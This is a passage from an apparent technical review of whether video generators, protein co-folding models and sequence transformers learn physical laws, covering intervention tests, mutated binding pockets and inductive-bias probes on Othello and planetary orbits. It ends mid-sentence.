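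Later work mostly agrees, though little of it isolates the effect of scale. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites the ball experiments and a 2026 evaluation by Huberman and colleagues as evidence that larger video models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics and instead imitate the nearest familiar example. It also reports that video models whose outputs violate physical laws still contain information about physical plausibility, so a wrong clip does not prove that the model has learned no physics.

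*Physis-Lang* (2026) fine-tuned Cosmos 3 models using a method that improves how captions describe physical events. Across four physics benchmarks, the average gain was 3.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 6.2 for the 16-billion and 5.0 for the 64-billion. This is indirect evidence about the effect of size. If size alone had taught the largest model what the captions convey, it should have gained much less than the smallest, but it gained more. *PhysVid* (2026) also reports better physics after attaching descriptions of the visible physical events to short segments of each video. Both results suggest that the content of the training data, as well as model size, limits these models. Neither paper tests extrapolation, so the models could have improved by covering more cases rather than by learning the mechanisms.

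Some recent generators get relations wrong that hold at any scale. In one generated clip in *Principia* (2026), for example, springs push two blocks of different mass similar distances. In another, a solid cylinder correctly rolls ahead of a hollow one, though this case looks harder. Individual clips can't show whether larger generators make such errors less often. The paper compares model sizes for vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, and finds that the larger versions of Qwen and Gemini did slightly worse overall.

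A decisive test on a large generator is difficult because outsiders rarely know its training data, and so cannot tell which requests lie outside their range. *PhysWeep* (2026) proposes a workable substitute. The tester requests many values $\theta$ of a physical quantity, some common in natural video and some rare or absent, and fits the relevant law to each generated motion to recover the value $\hat\theta$ that the clip actually shows. Clips that fit no version of the law well count as non-physical. The relative error,

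$$\frac{|\hat\theta-\theta|}{|\theta|+\delta},$$

with a small $\delta$ to avoid division by zero, is averaged separately over common and rare values, and the difference between the two averages is the extrapolation gap.

The pattern of errors is as informative as their size. Suppose $\theta$ is the strength of gravity. If every clip shows 9.81 m/s² regardless of the value requested, the generator ignores the number. If gravity in the clips matches the request up to some value and then stays there, the generator is clamping at the limit of what it has learned, as the copier does. Repeating the test on several sizes of one model would show whether scaling raises that limit or removes it. The tester also needs an object of known size in the scene, because a slow fall on screen can mean either weak gravity or a distant camera.

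## Intervention experiments: changing a cause and checking the effect

In an intervention experiment, a tester changes one cause, keeps everything else the same, and compares the change in the output with the change that physics requires. For example, the tester can ask a video generator for weaker gravity and time how long an object takes to fall. This measures interventional accuracy directly, which observational fit cannot do, as the example of the lamp and the floor showed.

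### How to score a response

Suppose that changing the cause alters some measurable result by $\Delta y$ in the real system and by $\Delta\hat y$ in the generated videos. A simple score is

$$N=\frac{|\Delta\hat y-\Delta y|}{|\Delta y|}.$$

The score is 0 if the model's output changes by the correct amount and 1 if it doesn't change. In the falling-ball example, moving a 5 m drop from Earth to the Moon lengthens the fall by 1.47 s. The model with gravity as a separate variable reproduces this change and scores 0. The other three score 1, including the power curve, which gives the correct fall time for every height on Earth. Because the score compares changes, constant errors cancel out, so a generator whose balls always land 0.2 s late can still score 0.

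Most of these experiments use simulated scenes because the tester has to know the true change. Simulated scenes also show how large the measuring program's errors are. Chance is also a problem because two clips made from the same request can differ if they start from different noise. A number called the seed determines this noise.

### Asking for different physics

Seeds mattered a great deal in *PhysWeep*, which applied its sweep of requested values to three older open generators (LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter). The scenes show a plain disk that flies through the air, bounces, swings, hangs on a spring or slides down a slope. The researchers varied gravity, bounciness, friction, spring stiffness, and the frequency and damping of the swing. They gave each generator a first frame and a prompt describing the value, and ran every value with every seed.

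The slope of the response is how much the recovered value changes when the requested value rises by 1. On the simulator's own clips, the slope was 1.0001. For gravity, it was −0.015 for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter, so none of the three models detectably responded to the requested value.

LTX-Video mostly left the disk near its starting point, even when the prompt asked for violent acceleration. CogVideoX generated smooth falls, but their acceleration depended on the seed. With one seed the disk accelerated at about 11.4 m/s² whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15, and with another at about 7.1. This rules out clamping and a single default, which would give the same rate with every seed. The two rates average 9.25 m/s², close enough to Earth's 9.81 that a tester who averaged over seeds might wrongly conclude that the model had learned Earth's gravity.

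The evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. Ten of the 18 combinations of model and quantity gave no clip with motion clean enough to measure, in some cases because the clips were too short for a full oscillation. Only five gave enough measurable clips to estimate a slope. The data rule out even a weak response to gravity for LTX-Video, but for the other two gravity slopes they rule out only a full response. A disk on an empty background is also unlike the footage these models trained on.

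In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten generators, some released in 2026, on richer scenes. They simulated 20 kinds of household interaction, such as a book sliding into a can, and set gravity, friction and initial speed separately. Each generator received the first frame and a prompt stating the values. To measure one of these quantities in a generated clip, the researchers reran the scene in the simulator with many values of that quantity and took the value whose simulated motion best matched the clip.

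During each replay they held the other quantities fixed, because a clip may not contain enough information to determine each one separately. For example, an object sliding on a level surface slows at a rate of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. With $\mu=0.4$ on Earth this is 3.9 m/s², and $\mu=0.2$ under twice Earth's gravity looks the same. The recovered gravity is therefore the value that matches the clip's motion, assuming the friction is as requested.

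The table shows the typical relative error in each quantity for the simulator's own clips and for five of the ten generators.

| | Gravity | Friction | Initial speed | Both outcomes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clips | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | – |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 23.1% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 12.3% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 86.5% | 77.0% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
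| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 30.7% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 0% |

No generator followed the requested physics. Some of the error comes from clips with too little motion to measure, which count as 100 percent wrong. But the recovered gravity also failed to rise and fall with the requested gravity. Within a scene, their rank correlation was between −0.13 and 0.16 for all ten models, compared with 0.77 for the simulated clips. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², one of MiniMax-H3's clips matched 11.8 m/s².

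The last column comes from 51 pairs of settings on either side of a threshold. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slow one leaves it on the table. A model gets credit only if both clips end correctly. Tossing a coin for each clip would score 25 percent, and generating the same ending every time would score 0. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B scored above 25 percent, and reached 42.1 percent with more detailed prompts, but both kinds of prompt described outcomes. With prompts that left out the outcomes under test, no model scored above 12.0 percent.

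A correct ending is weak evidence of correct dynamics. Of the 2,385 gravity measurements that the researchers could compare with an outcome, 929 had a large error but the right outcome, and 48 had a small error but the wrong outcome. Measures of visual similarity were even less informative. On three standard measures, a video that repeated the first frame was closer to the true clip than any generator's output.

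Li, Zhang and colleagues then trained one of the weaker models, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, on their simulated videos and added a component that encodes the requested values as numbers. On four kinds of interaction left out of training, the error in gravity fell from 140.3 percent to between 39.8 and 68.6 percent, depending on the version and the prompts. The error in speed fell from 93.1 percent to between 13.0 and 16.4 percent. So a generator can learn to connect a stated number with motion, and a lack of such examples probably explains part of the original failure. The new interactions used familiar objects and ranges of values, so they don't test extrapolation. More accurate values also didn't guarantee more accurate endings, since one version scored 4.8 percent on the 51 pairs with detailed prompts, down from 8.3 percent before training.

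Developers can also write a law into the training objective. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, estimated the velocity $\phi_t$ of each part of the picture from one frame to the next and penalised the generator whenever

$$\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}$$

differed from zero, that is, whenever the acceleration changed. They report more physical motion in falls, throws and slides, including at heights, speeds and levels of friction outside the training range. But this penalty is zero for any constant acceleration. A ball that falls at half the correct rate passes, and so does one that hangs motionless. A generator could also avoid the penalty by making the object vanish, which is why Le and colleagues added a second term that compares its appearance with a simulated video. Their result cannot tell us whether a generator would find the law without help,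 because they supplied the law.

### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the physical law out of the training objective. They simulated a lamp hanging from a ceiling and shook the ceiling sideways, using the floor motion of buildings in recorded earthquakes. The generator receives a first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's position 120 times a second, and two numbers for the pendulum's length. It must generate 12 s of the lamp's swing. It generates 2 s at a time, continuing from the previous 2 s of its own output.

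The researchers adapted six open video models (Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA). They froze the original weights and trained small additions on 5,206 simulated videos. They used the usual objective of removing noise from video, with extra weight on the foreground.

The lamp and its rod behave as one rigid body. Its angle $\theta$ from the vertical changes according to

$$L\ddot\theta=-g\sin\theta-\ddot u\cos\theta-2\zeta\sqrt{gL}\,\dot\theta.$$

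Here $u$ is the position of the ceiling, $L$ is the effective length of the pendulum, and each dot stands for a rate of change. On the right, the first term is gravity pulling the lamp back towards the vertical, the second is the effect of the ceiling's acceleration, and the third is slight damping, with $\zeta=0.005$. With so little damping, a swing lasts many times longer than a 2 s window, so the lamp's motion depends on how it was already moving as well as on the current shaking.

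To test whether the shaking drove the generated lamp's motion, the researchers changed the shaking halfway through 24 unseen cases. From the sixth second on, they halved it, replaced it with different shaking, or stopped it, producing 63 edited versions. They scored each change in motion much as described above, averaging over time, and counted a model as following the edit if the score was below 0.5 and the change correlated positively with the true one. Wan followed 60 of the 63 edits, SANA followed 27, and the other four models followed between 53 and 63. The threshold is generous because it allows an error almost half as large as the true change, but a model that ignored the edit would have scored above 0.74 every time.

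### Three levels of the law

A lamp's motion can be roughly right without satisfying the whole equation, so the researchers tested three consequences of the equation, each harder to detect in ordinary motion than the last.

For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is nearly $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ is nearly 1, so the equation becomes linear and predicts resonance. Let $\Omega$ be the frequency of the shaking divided by the lamp's natural frequency. If we ignore damping and track the point at distance $L$ from the pivot, the lamp moves $1/|1-\Omega^2|$ times as far as the ceiling. It moves a third further than the ceiling at half the natural frequency and a third as far at twice the natural frequency. Near the natural frequency, the swing becomes very large. All six models reproduced this pattern, and their response at resonance was within 6 percent of the correct size.

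The rod also keeps the lamp on an arc. At distance $D$ from the pivot, a sideways displacement $x$ raises the lamp by

$$z=D-\sqrt{D^2-x^2}.$$

With a 1 m rod, moving the lamp 50 cm sideways raises it by 13 cm. The ceiling moves only sideways, so no input specifies this rise. The researchers measured departures from the arc on a scale where a lamp on the arc scores 0 and one that never rises scores 1. Five models stayed below 0.5. SANA reached 0.64 for swings between 10° and 30°.

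The third consequence is that wide swings take longer. A linear pendulum has the same period at every amplitude, but the pull of gravity grows with $\sin\theta$, which is smaller than $\theta$, so the period $T$ of a real pendulum grows with the release angle $\theta_0$:

$$\frac{T}{T_0}=\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\varphi}}\approx 1+\frac{\theta_0^2}{16},\qquad k=\sin\frac{\theta_0}{2}.$$

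Here $T_0$ is the period of very small swings, and $\theta_0$ is in radians. The integral gives a factor of 1.0019 at 10° and 1.0732 at 60°, so the period is 7.1 percent longer at 60°. For a 1 m pendulum, it grows from 2.01 to 2.15 s. The difference is about three and a half frames per swing at 24 frames a second, and after five swings the lamp is 0.7 s behind a linear pendulum.

To measure this, the researchers stopped the shaking and released the lamp from different angles. They first showed each model 2 s of a correct swing that ended at the release position. Five of the six models then lengthened the period at both 45° and 60°, by a median of 0.60 to 1.32 times the correct amount. The sixth, SANA, did so only at 45°. The models could have copied the period from the 2 s they were shown, so the researchers replaced that swing with one that had the period of a linear pendulum and ended in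 the same frame. The lengthening shrank by only 0.02 to 0.20 times the correct amount.

| Model | Mean horizontal error | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, after 2 s of video | Longer period, from a still image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 18.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | in 3 of 4 seeds |
| Hunyuan | 22.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cosmos | 24.9 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
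| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SANA | 62.0 mm | yes | no | no | no |

For the arc and the longer period, "yes" means the typical result was closer to the correct value than to the value the next simpler model gives, so there can still be sizeable errors.

Li, Wang and colleagues stress that the training videos contain little information about the third consequence. The nonlinear part of the motion makes up only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement. The square root of 0.0074 is 0.086, so the nonlinear part is typically about 9 percent as large as the swing. It is also concentrated in the 1.0 percent of training windows (roughly 300, at six per video) in which the lamp swings beyond 45°.

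The 45° releases therefore lie within the range of amplitudes in the training data. The 60° releases may or may not, since the paper doesn't state the largest training angle. So the experiment shows that the models can learn a weak and rare effect, but not that they can extend it to amplitudes absent from the training data.

The lengths are a clearer test of extrapolation. The training pendulums were between 0.81 and 1.51 m long, and the researchers also tested 0.70 and 1.76 m. They fitted the equation to each generated swing to find the implied length. For Wan, Hunyuan and Helios, this length was always outside the training range on the correct side, and Wan's median error was at most 6.3 percent. A model that imitated the nearest training length would have been off by 14 to 17 percent. Kang and colleagues found a different result with unfamiliar speeds, where their models generated motion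 closer to the speeds seen in training. However, some of those speeds were 50 percent beyond the training range, while the lengths here were only about 15 percent beyond it.

### Lamps that do not fall

When the models were given a single still image of the lamp instead of 2 s of video, most failed at wide angles. In Hunyuan's and Helios's videos, the lamp stayed frozen in midair in all 40 releases from 60°. Other failures included swings that shrank, kept the same period at every amplitude, or became faster at wide angles. Only Wan usually got the longer period of wide swings right.

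Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to missing information about the lamp's state, not to a failure to learn the law of motion. A pendulum's next movement depends on its position and velocity, and a still image shows only its position. This is plausible, since Hunyuan's lamp swings correctly once the input shows it moving. However, a still image also lacks velocity at 10° and 20°, and all six models produced a swing in at least 78 of 80 releases from those angles. Every training video starts with the lamp at rest, presumably hanging straight down, so a motionless lamp at 60° is an unfamiliar starting point. The failure therefore looks at least partly like poor extrapolation. Under the pendulum equation, an unsupported lamp at rest at 60° starts to fall at once, just as it does at smaller angles.

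Another experiment gave the models conflicting information about the pendulum's length. In training, the picture and the numbers always agreed, so a model could use either. When the researchers supplied a wrong number, the period still followed the picture. Changing the number should have altered the natural period by 17 percent, but the period in Wan's output changed by 0.31 percent. The models had learned to respond to the visible length, which is the real cause, so a user could not set the length by typing a number.

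Reading the length from the picture also helped in scenes unlike the training videos, which all showed a single lamp. When two or three objects hung from the same ceiling, each swung at its own period. For Wan, Helios and Hunyuan, the lengths implied by these periods correlated with the true lengths at 0.92 to 0.96. From a photograph of a real lamp, Wan generated swings with an implied length of 1.44 to 1.63 m, while the lamp's geometry gives 1.41 to 1.57 m.

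### What the lamp experiment supports

The experiment shows that these networks can learn the law of the pendulum from a few thousand suitable videos without a physics term. It does not show that video generators learn the law from internet footage, because before the adaptation none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most could not keep the lamp's shape.

The video models' earlier training helped them apply what they had learned from the lamp videos to new lengths and scenes. For comparison, the researchers trained two smaller networks on the same videos, without any previous training on video generation. Both lengthened the period correctly after 2 s of video, so the lamp videos were enough to teach the longer period. On ordinary test cases they had only about half of Wan's error, and would have looked better than Wan if judged by prediction error alone.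 But their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. With three objects in the scene, they merged everything into one object in the centre.

Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in unseen cases, regardless of what happens inside the network. In this report's terms, this is interventional accuracy with respect to the shaking, the length and, within limits, the amplitude. It is not evidence of internal implementation, and it does not cover gravity, which was the same in every video. The models may have absorbed $g$ into a relation between length and period, as the power curve did in the falling-ball example.

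Two further results are evidence against Wan having learned the complete mechanism. The damping of its generated swing rose by up to a factor of two when each window contributed fewer new frames before the next one started, although nothing in the scene had changed. The researchers also trained one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. It learned how the block lifts off and rocks, but when the block hit the floor, its rotation slowed by only 31% of the correct amount. The usual training objective may penalize errors in impacts only weakly, because an impact is over in an instant while gravity acts throughout every swing.

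### Breaking a protein's binding site

Protein structure models allow the same kind of test in chemistry. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, often with a pocket where a smaller molecule, the ligand, can bind. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, generate the positions of the protein's and ligand's atoms together. The mechanism is the set of forces between those atoms. For example, opposite charges attract, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space.

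Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the binding pocket and checked whether the models still placed the ligand there. Their main example was the protein CDK2 with ATP, which cells use to carry energy. They replaced all 11 amino acids in close contact with ATP in three ways. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of the contacts that hold the ligand. The second used phenylalanine to fill the pocket with bulky rings. The third swapped each amino acid for one with very different size and polarity.

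The researchers tested AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four kept ATP in the pocket in much the same position. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 left it entirely inside, and the other two moved it but were still biased towards the old site. Several structures had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. After every change, three of the four models still placed the inhibitor almost where it binds in the unaltered protein.

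They then applied the three changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms lie, on average, within 2 Å (2 ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold3 placed 78 percent of the ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the changes, it still placed 42 to 52 percent in the original position. Comparing these figures directly suggests that 54 to 67 percent of the correct placements remained after the pocket was destroyed.

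A model is sometimes right to leave ATP in place after the protein is altered. In the researchers' physical simulations, ATP spent 61 percent of the time bound to normal CDK2 and 42 percent bound to the glycine version, because it can still bind to the protein's backbone. It never stayed bound to the phenylalanine or swapped versions. The glycine test is therefore weak evidence about whether the models have learned the physics, and the argument depends mainly on the other two versions. The simulations covered only a few examples, not the 285 complexes.

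Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand. They attached methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In their simulation, glucose still spent 81 percent of the time bound with one methyl group, but only 6 percent with two. Chai-1 moved the glucose out completely after the first methyl group, which was too early according to the simulation, although the researchers describe it as the expected response. AlphaFold3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond. The researchers also replaced ATP's negatively charged end with groups carrying up to three positive charges. In simulations, the altered molecules did not bind in the original position. At the highest charge, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 shifted the molecule partly out of the pocket, while Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold barely moved it.

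The models thus respond to some changes in the chemistry, but often too little and sometimes at the wrong point. Masters and colleagues offer a convincing reason. Besides the protein's own sequence, most co-folding models receive the sequences of related proteins and, often, known structures of similar ones. After 11 mutations, a database search probably returns the same relatives as before, so most of the input still describes a protein with a working pocket. As with the lamp given a wrong number for its length, two inputs that always agreed in training now disagree, and nothing in the training data taught the model to rely on the mutated sequence over those of its relatives.

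### Familiar pockets and new ligands

If a co-folding model mainly recalls similar complexes from its training data, it should do worse on new complexes that are less similar to them. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found this pattern in four models on 2,600 systems. This correlation is weaker evidence than a mutation test, because unusual complexes may be harder for other reasons. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a related drop for peptides, which are short protein chains. Boltz-2 did best on a set that overlapped with its training data, but its advantage disappeared on complexes without such overlap, where all three co-folding models were substantially less accurate.

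Memorizing whole complexes cannot be the full explanation, though. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on new structures of a coronavirus enzyme and found that the models could accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. They put 92 to 94 percent of the ligands in the right area of the pocket. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that was given the enzyme's structure, placed 83 percent there. But other structures of the enzyme were already known, so this tests new ligands in a familiar pocket.

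The same project gives a more demanding test, because some ligands change the enzyme's shape. According to the later version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, AlphaFold3 predicted 4 of the 19 twisted backbones and none of the 20 open loops seen in the experiments. AlphaFold3 also predicted 8 twists that did not occur. So it usually placed the ligand correctly but rarely predicted how the protein's shape would change, although the packing of molecules in the crystals may have caused some of these changes.

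*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* found a similar split in kinases, the family of enzymes that includes CDK2. For the kinase LRRK2 with one inhibitor, the predictions that got the overall fold right placed the inhibitor within 1.3 Å of its true position. But the models mostly missed an unusual orientation of one amino acid that no structure had shown before 2025. The Chai-1 setting that placed the inhibitor most accurately got that part of the protein wrong.

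*Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* cites the mutation experiments and reports a similar insensitivity. AlphaFold3's error estimate did not correlate with binding strength, and ligands designed for one kinase also scored well on others with a cysteine, a reactive amino acid, in a similar place. The second finding is weaker evidence than the first because some of these ligands may really bind to several kinases.

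### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

Before the mutation experiments, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argued in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that an earlier AlphaFold had learned something about the physics of folding. A protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape. Predicting that shape from physics requires a function that gives the energy of any candidate shape and a way to search an enormous number of candidates. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold had learned such a function and used related sequences mainly for the search. Pairs of amino acids that mutate together across related proteins are often in contact, so these pairs help narrow the search.

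To test this, they removed the related sequences and gave AlphaFold a finished candidate structure. If it had learned an energy function, its confidence should be higher for candidates closer to the true structure. They used 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. The average rank correlation between AlphaFold's score and the candidates' accuracy was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta. Without related sequences or a candidate structure, AlphaFold predicted the same proteins badly, as the proposal implies.

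AlphaFold's training data may have included some of those 133 structures. A second test, on proteins from the 2020 prediction contest CASP14, is therefore more informative. In that test, ranking candidates by AlphaFold's score selected better ones than any method entered in the contest. This is good evidence that the network can estimate how well a sequence fits a shape, even without the related sequences that Masters and colleagues blame for the later failures.

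The two findings are compatible. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for a function that is best near the true structure and gets worse away from it, not for the physical free energy. Such a function can rank candidate structures for a natural protein correctly and still be wrong about a pocket with 11 unnatural mutations. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* supports this reading. AlphaFold's scores correlated with how strongly various proteins bind to the protein LC8, and the researchers concluded that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, the stable structures. AlphaFold's training data is full of stable structures, so it had few examples from which to learn the function for a ruined binding site.

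## Transfer experiments: whether the model uses the law when it learns something new

The intervention experiments changed a scene and recorded the model's response. A transfer experiment teaches the model something new from a few examples, then checks its predictions for cases where the examples alone don't determine the answer.

Suppose each model of the falling ball is given one new clip, a 1 m drop on the Moon that lasts 1.11 s, and must then predict how long a 4 m drop there takes. The model with gravity as a variable adjusts only that variable and correctly gives 2.22 s. The copier adds the clip to its library but still returns an Earth clip of 0.90 s. One clip can't determine the parabola's three coefficients. The power curve also gives 2.22 s if it adjusts only its constant, so a model can pass a transfer test without a separate variable for every cause.

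A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when several fit the examples. If a model has learned a law, its inductive bias should favour answers that agree with that law.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a general test. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a candidate world model, meaning a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to a state.
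2. She gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and draws 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. She fine-tunes a copy of the model on these examples and has it label other inputs.
4. She repeats this with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compares the model's predictions for pairs of inputs.

Many of the predictions have no correct answer, because the examples may not include the state in question. What matters is whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$, and $m_D(x)$ the model's label for it after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

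$$\text{R-IB}=P\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

One of the test systems is a line of positions, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes as a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" at every turn. The calls "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end on pad 3, while "right, right, right" ends on pad 4. Suppose a model gives these labels after fine-tuning on four datasets:

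| Calls | Pad | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| right, right, right, left | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right, right | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two histories that end on pad 3 agree in three of four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. The third history differs from the other two in three of eight comparisons, so D-IB is 0.375. Even a perfect model would reach only 0.5 on D-IB, because two states with random labels agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect, and the example's scores become 0.5 for R-IB and 0.75 for D-IB. On this scale, the two scores of a model that ignores the state add up to 1. If it always answers 0, it gets 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, and if it answers at random, it gets the reverse.

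### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move. With five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, did best on the probe, scoring 0.78 for respecting states and 0.92 for distinguishing them. The transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, scored 0.48 and 0.68. Its total of 1.16 is not far above the 1 that a network could get while ignoring the pads.

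The other game was Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. The networks were trained only on lists of moves from 20 million games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe. The same network with random initial weights, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on Othello had made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards.

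Results on three further tasks in the same paper suggest the opposite. The researchers trained the networks to answer questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer answered that question correctly 95.6 percent of the time with Othello training and 75.4 percent without it. All five types of network did better on all three tasks with Othello training, so that training had taught them something useful about the board.

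Vafa and colleagues write that models with better probe scores transfer better to these tasks. They cite correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and a ratio of the two scores, but report them without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same magnitudes, but all three are negative. Much of this negative correlation comes from an untrained recurrent network that distinguishes states almost perfectly but respects them poorly and transfers badly. The correlations stay negative without it. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot use the board in a new task.

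The researchers also tested whether the networks group together different Othello boards that allow the same legal moves. Training a network to predict moves does little to make it separate such boards until their legal moves differ. The researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

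This fits the idea that the networks group positions by their legal moves, but similarity between positions could also explain part of the gap. On the row of five pads, the middle three allow the same moves and are 1.3 pads apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 pads apart. A network that tends to confuse neighbouring pads would produce such a gap even without grouping them by legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other more than average.

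### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues chose planetary orbits for their main experiment because the history of astronomy offers a comparison. Johannes Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to other problems.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the coordinates of the star and planets every week or every six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

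The researchers then applied a version of the probe for continuous quantities, using labels that were simple functions of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned transformer made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in very similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and the predictions at the others were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 systems, the model predicted only the strength of the force. A symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, then looked for the law behind the predictions. The correct answer is

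$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\quad\text{and}\quad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five equations did not contain the distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that averages the nearest examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

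Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas alone don't establish this, because the search always returns some formula. If the predictions follow no simple law, the search will fit their errors with a different formula in each sample.

The strength of the force is also hard to test because it is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. Even a network that had learned Newton's laws perfectly could not work out the planet's mass from the coordinates. The researchers reduced this problem by supplying the correct force at two points in each test system, which would let a good learner infer the missing factor. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. The recovered formula was $F\propto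 m_1e^{-r}$, which grows with one mass and weakens with distance but is still not Newton's law.

The failure on our solar system is better evidence, because there the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. For a nearly circular orbit, the scaled force has a size close to 1 and points from the planet to the star, so a network only has to know where the planet is. A network that fails at this may have trouble with positions as well as with the force law.

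In a small additional test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions for each of five solar systems, along with the strength of the force at 10 of those positions. Most of their predictions for the remaining positions were poor. The prompt did not state that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise this as well as calculate the missing values. The result is weak evidence of whether the models had learned the law, because their training data included physics.

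### Two ways to predict an orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the orbit transformer receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn from data which intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout from the trained network's tokens explained only 86 percent of the variation in position. In this readout, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points.

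They then trained transformers on coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up quickly during generation and could send a planet into the sun. Adding noise to past positions during training largely solved this, and with the right amount of noise these networks predicted orbits better than the ones trained on tokens.

They also varied how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law needs only two:

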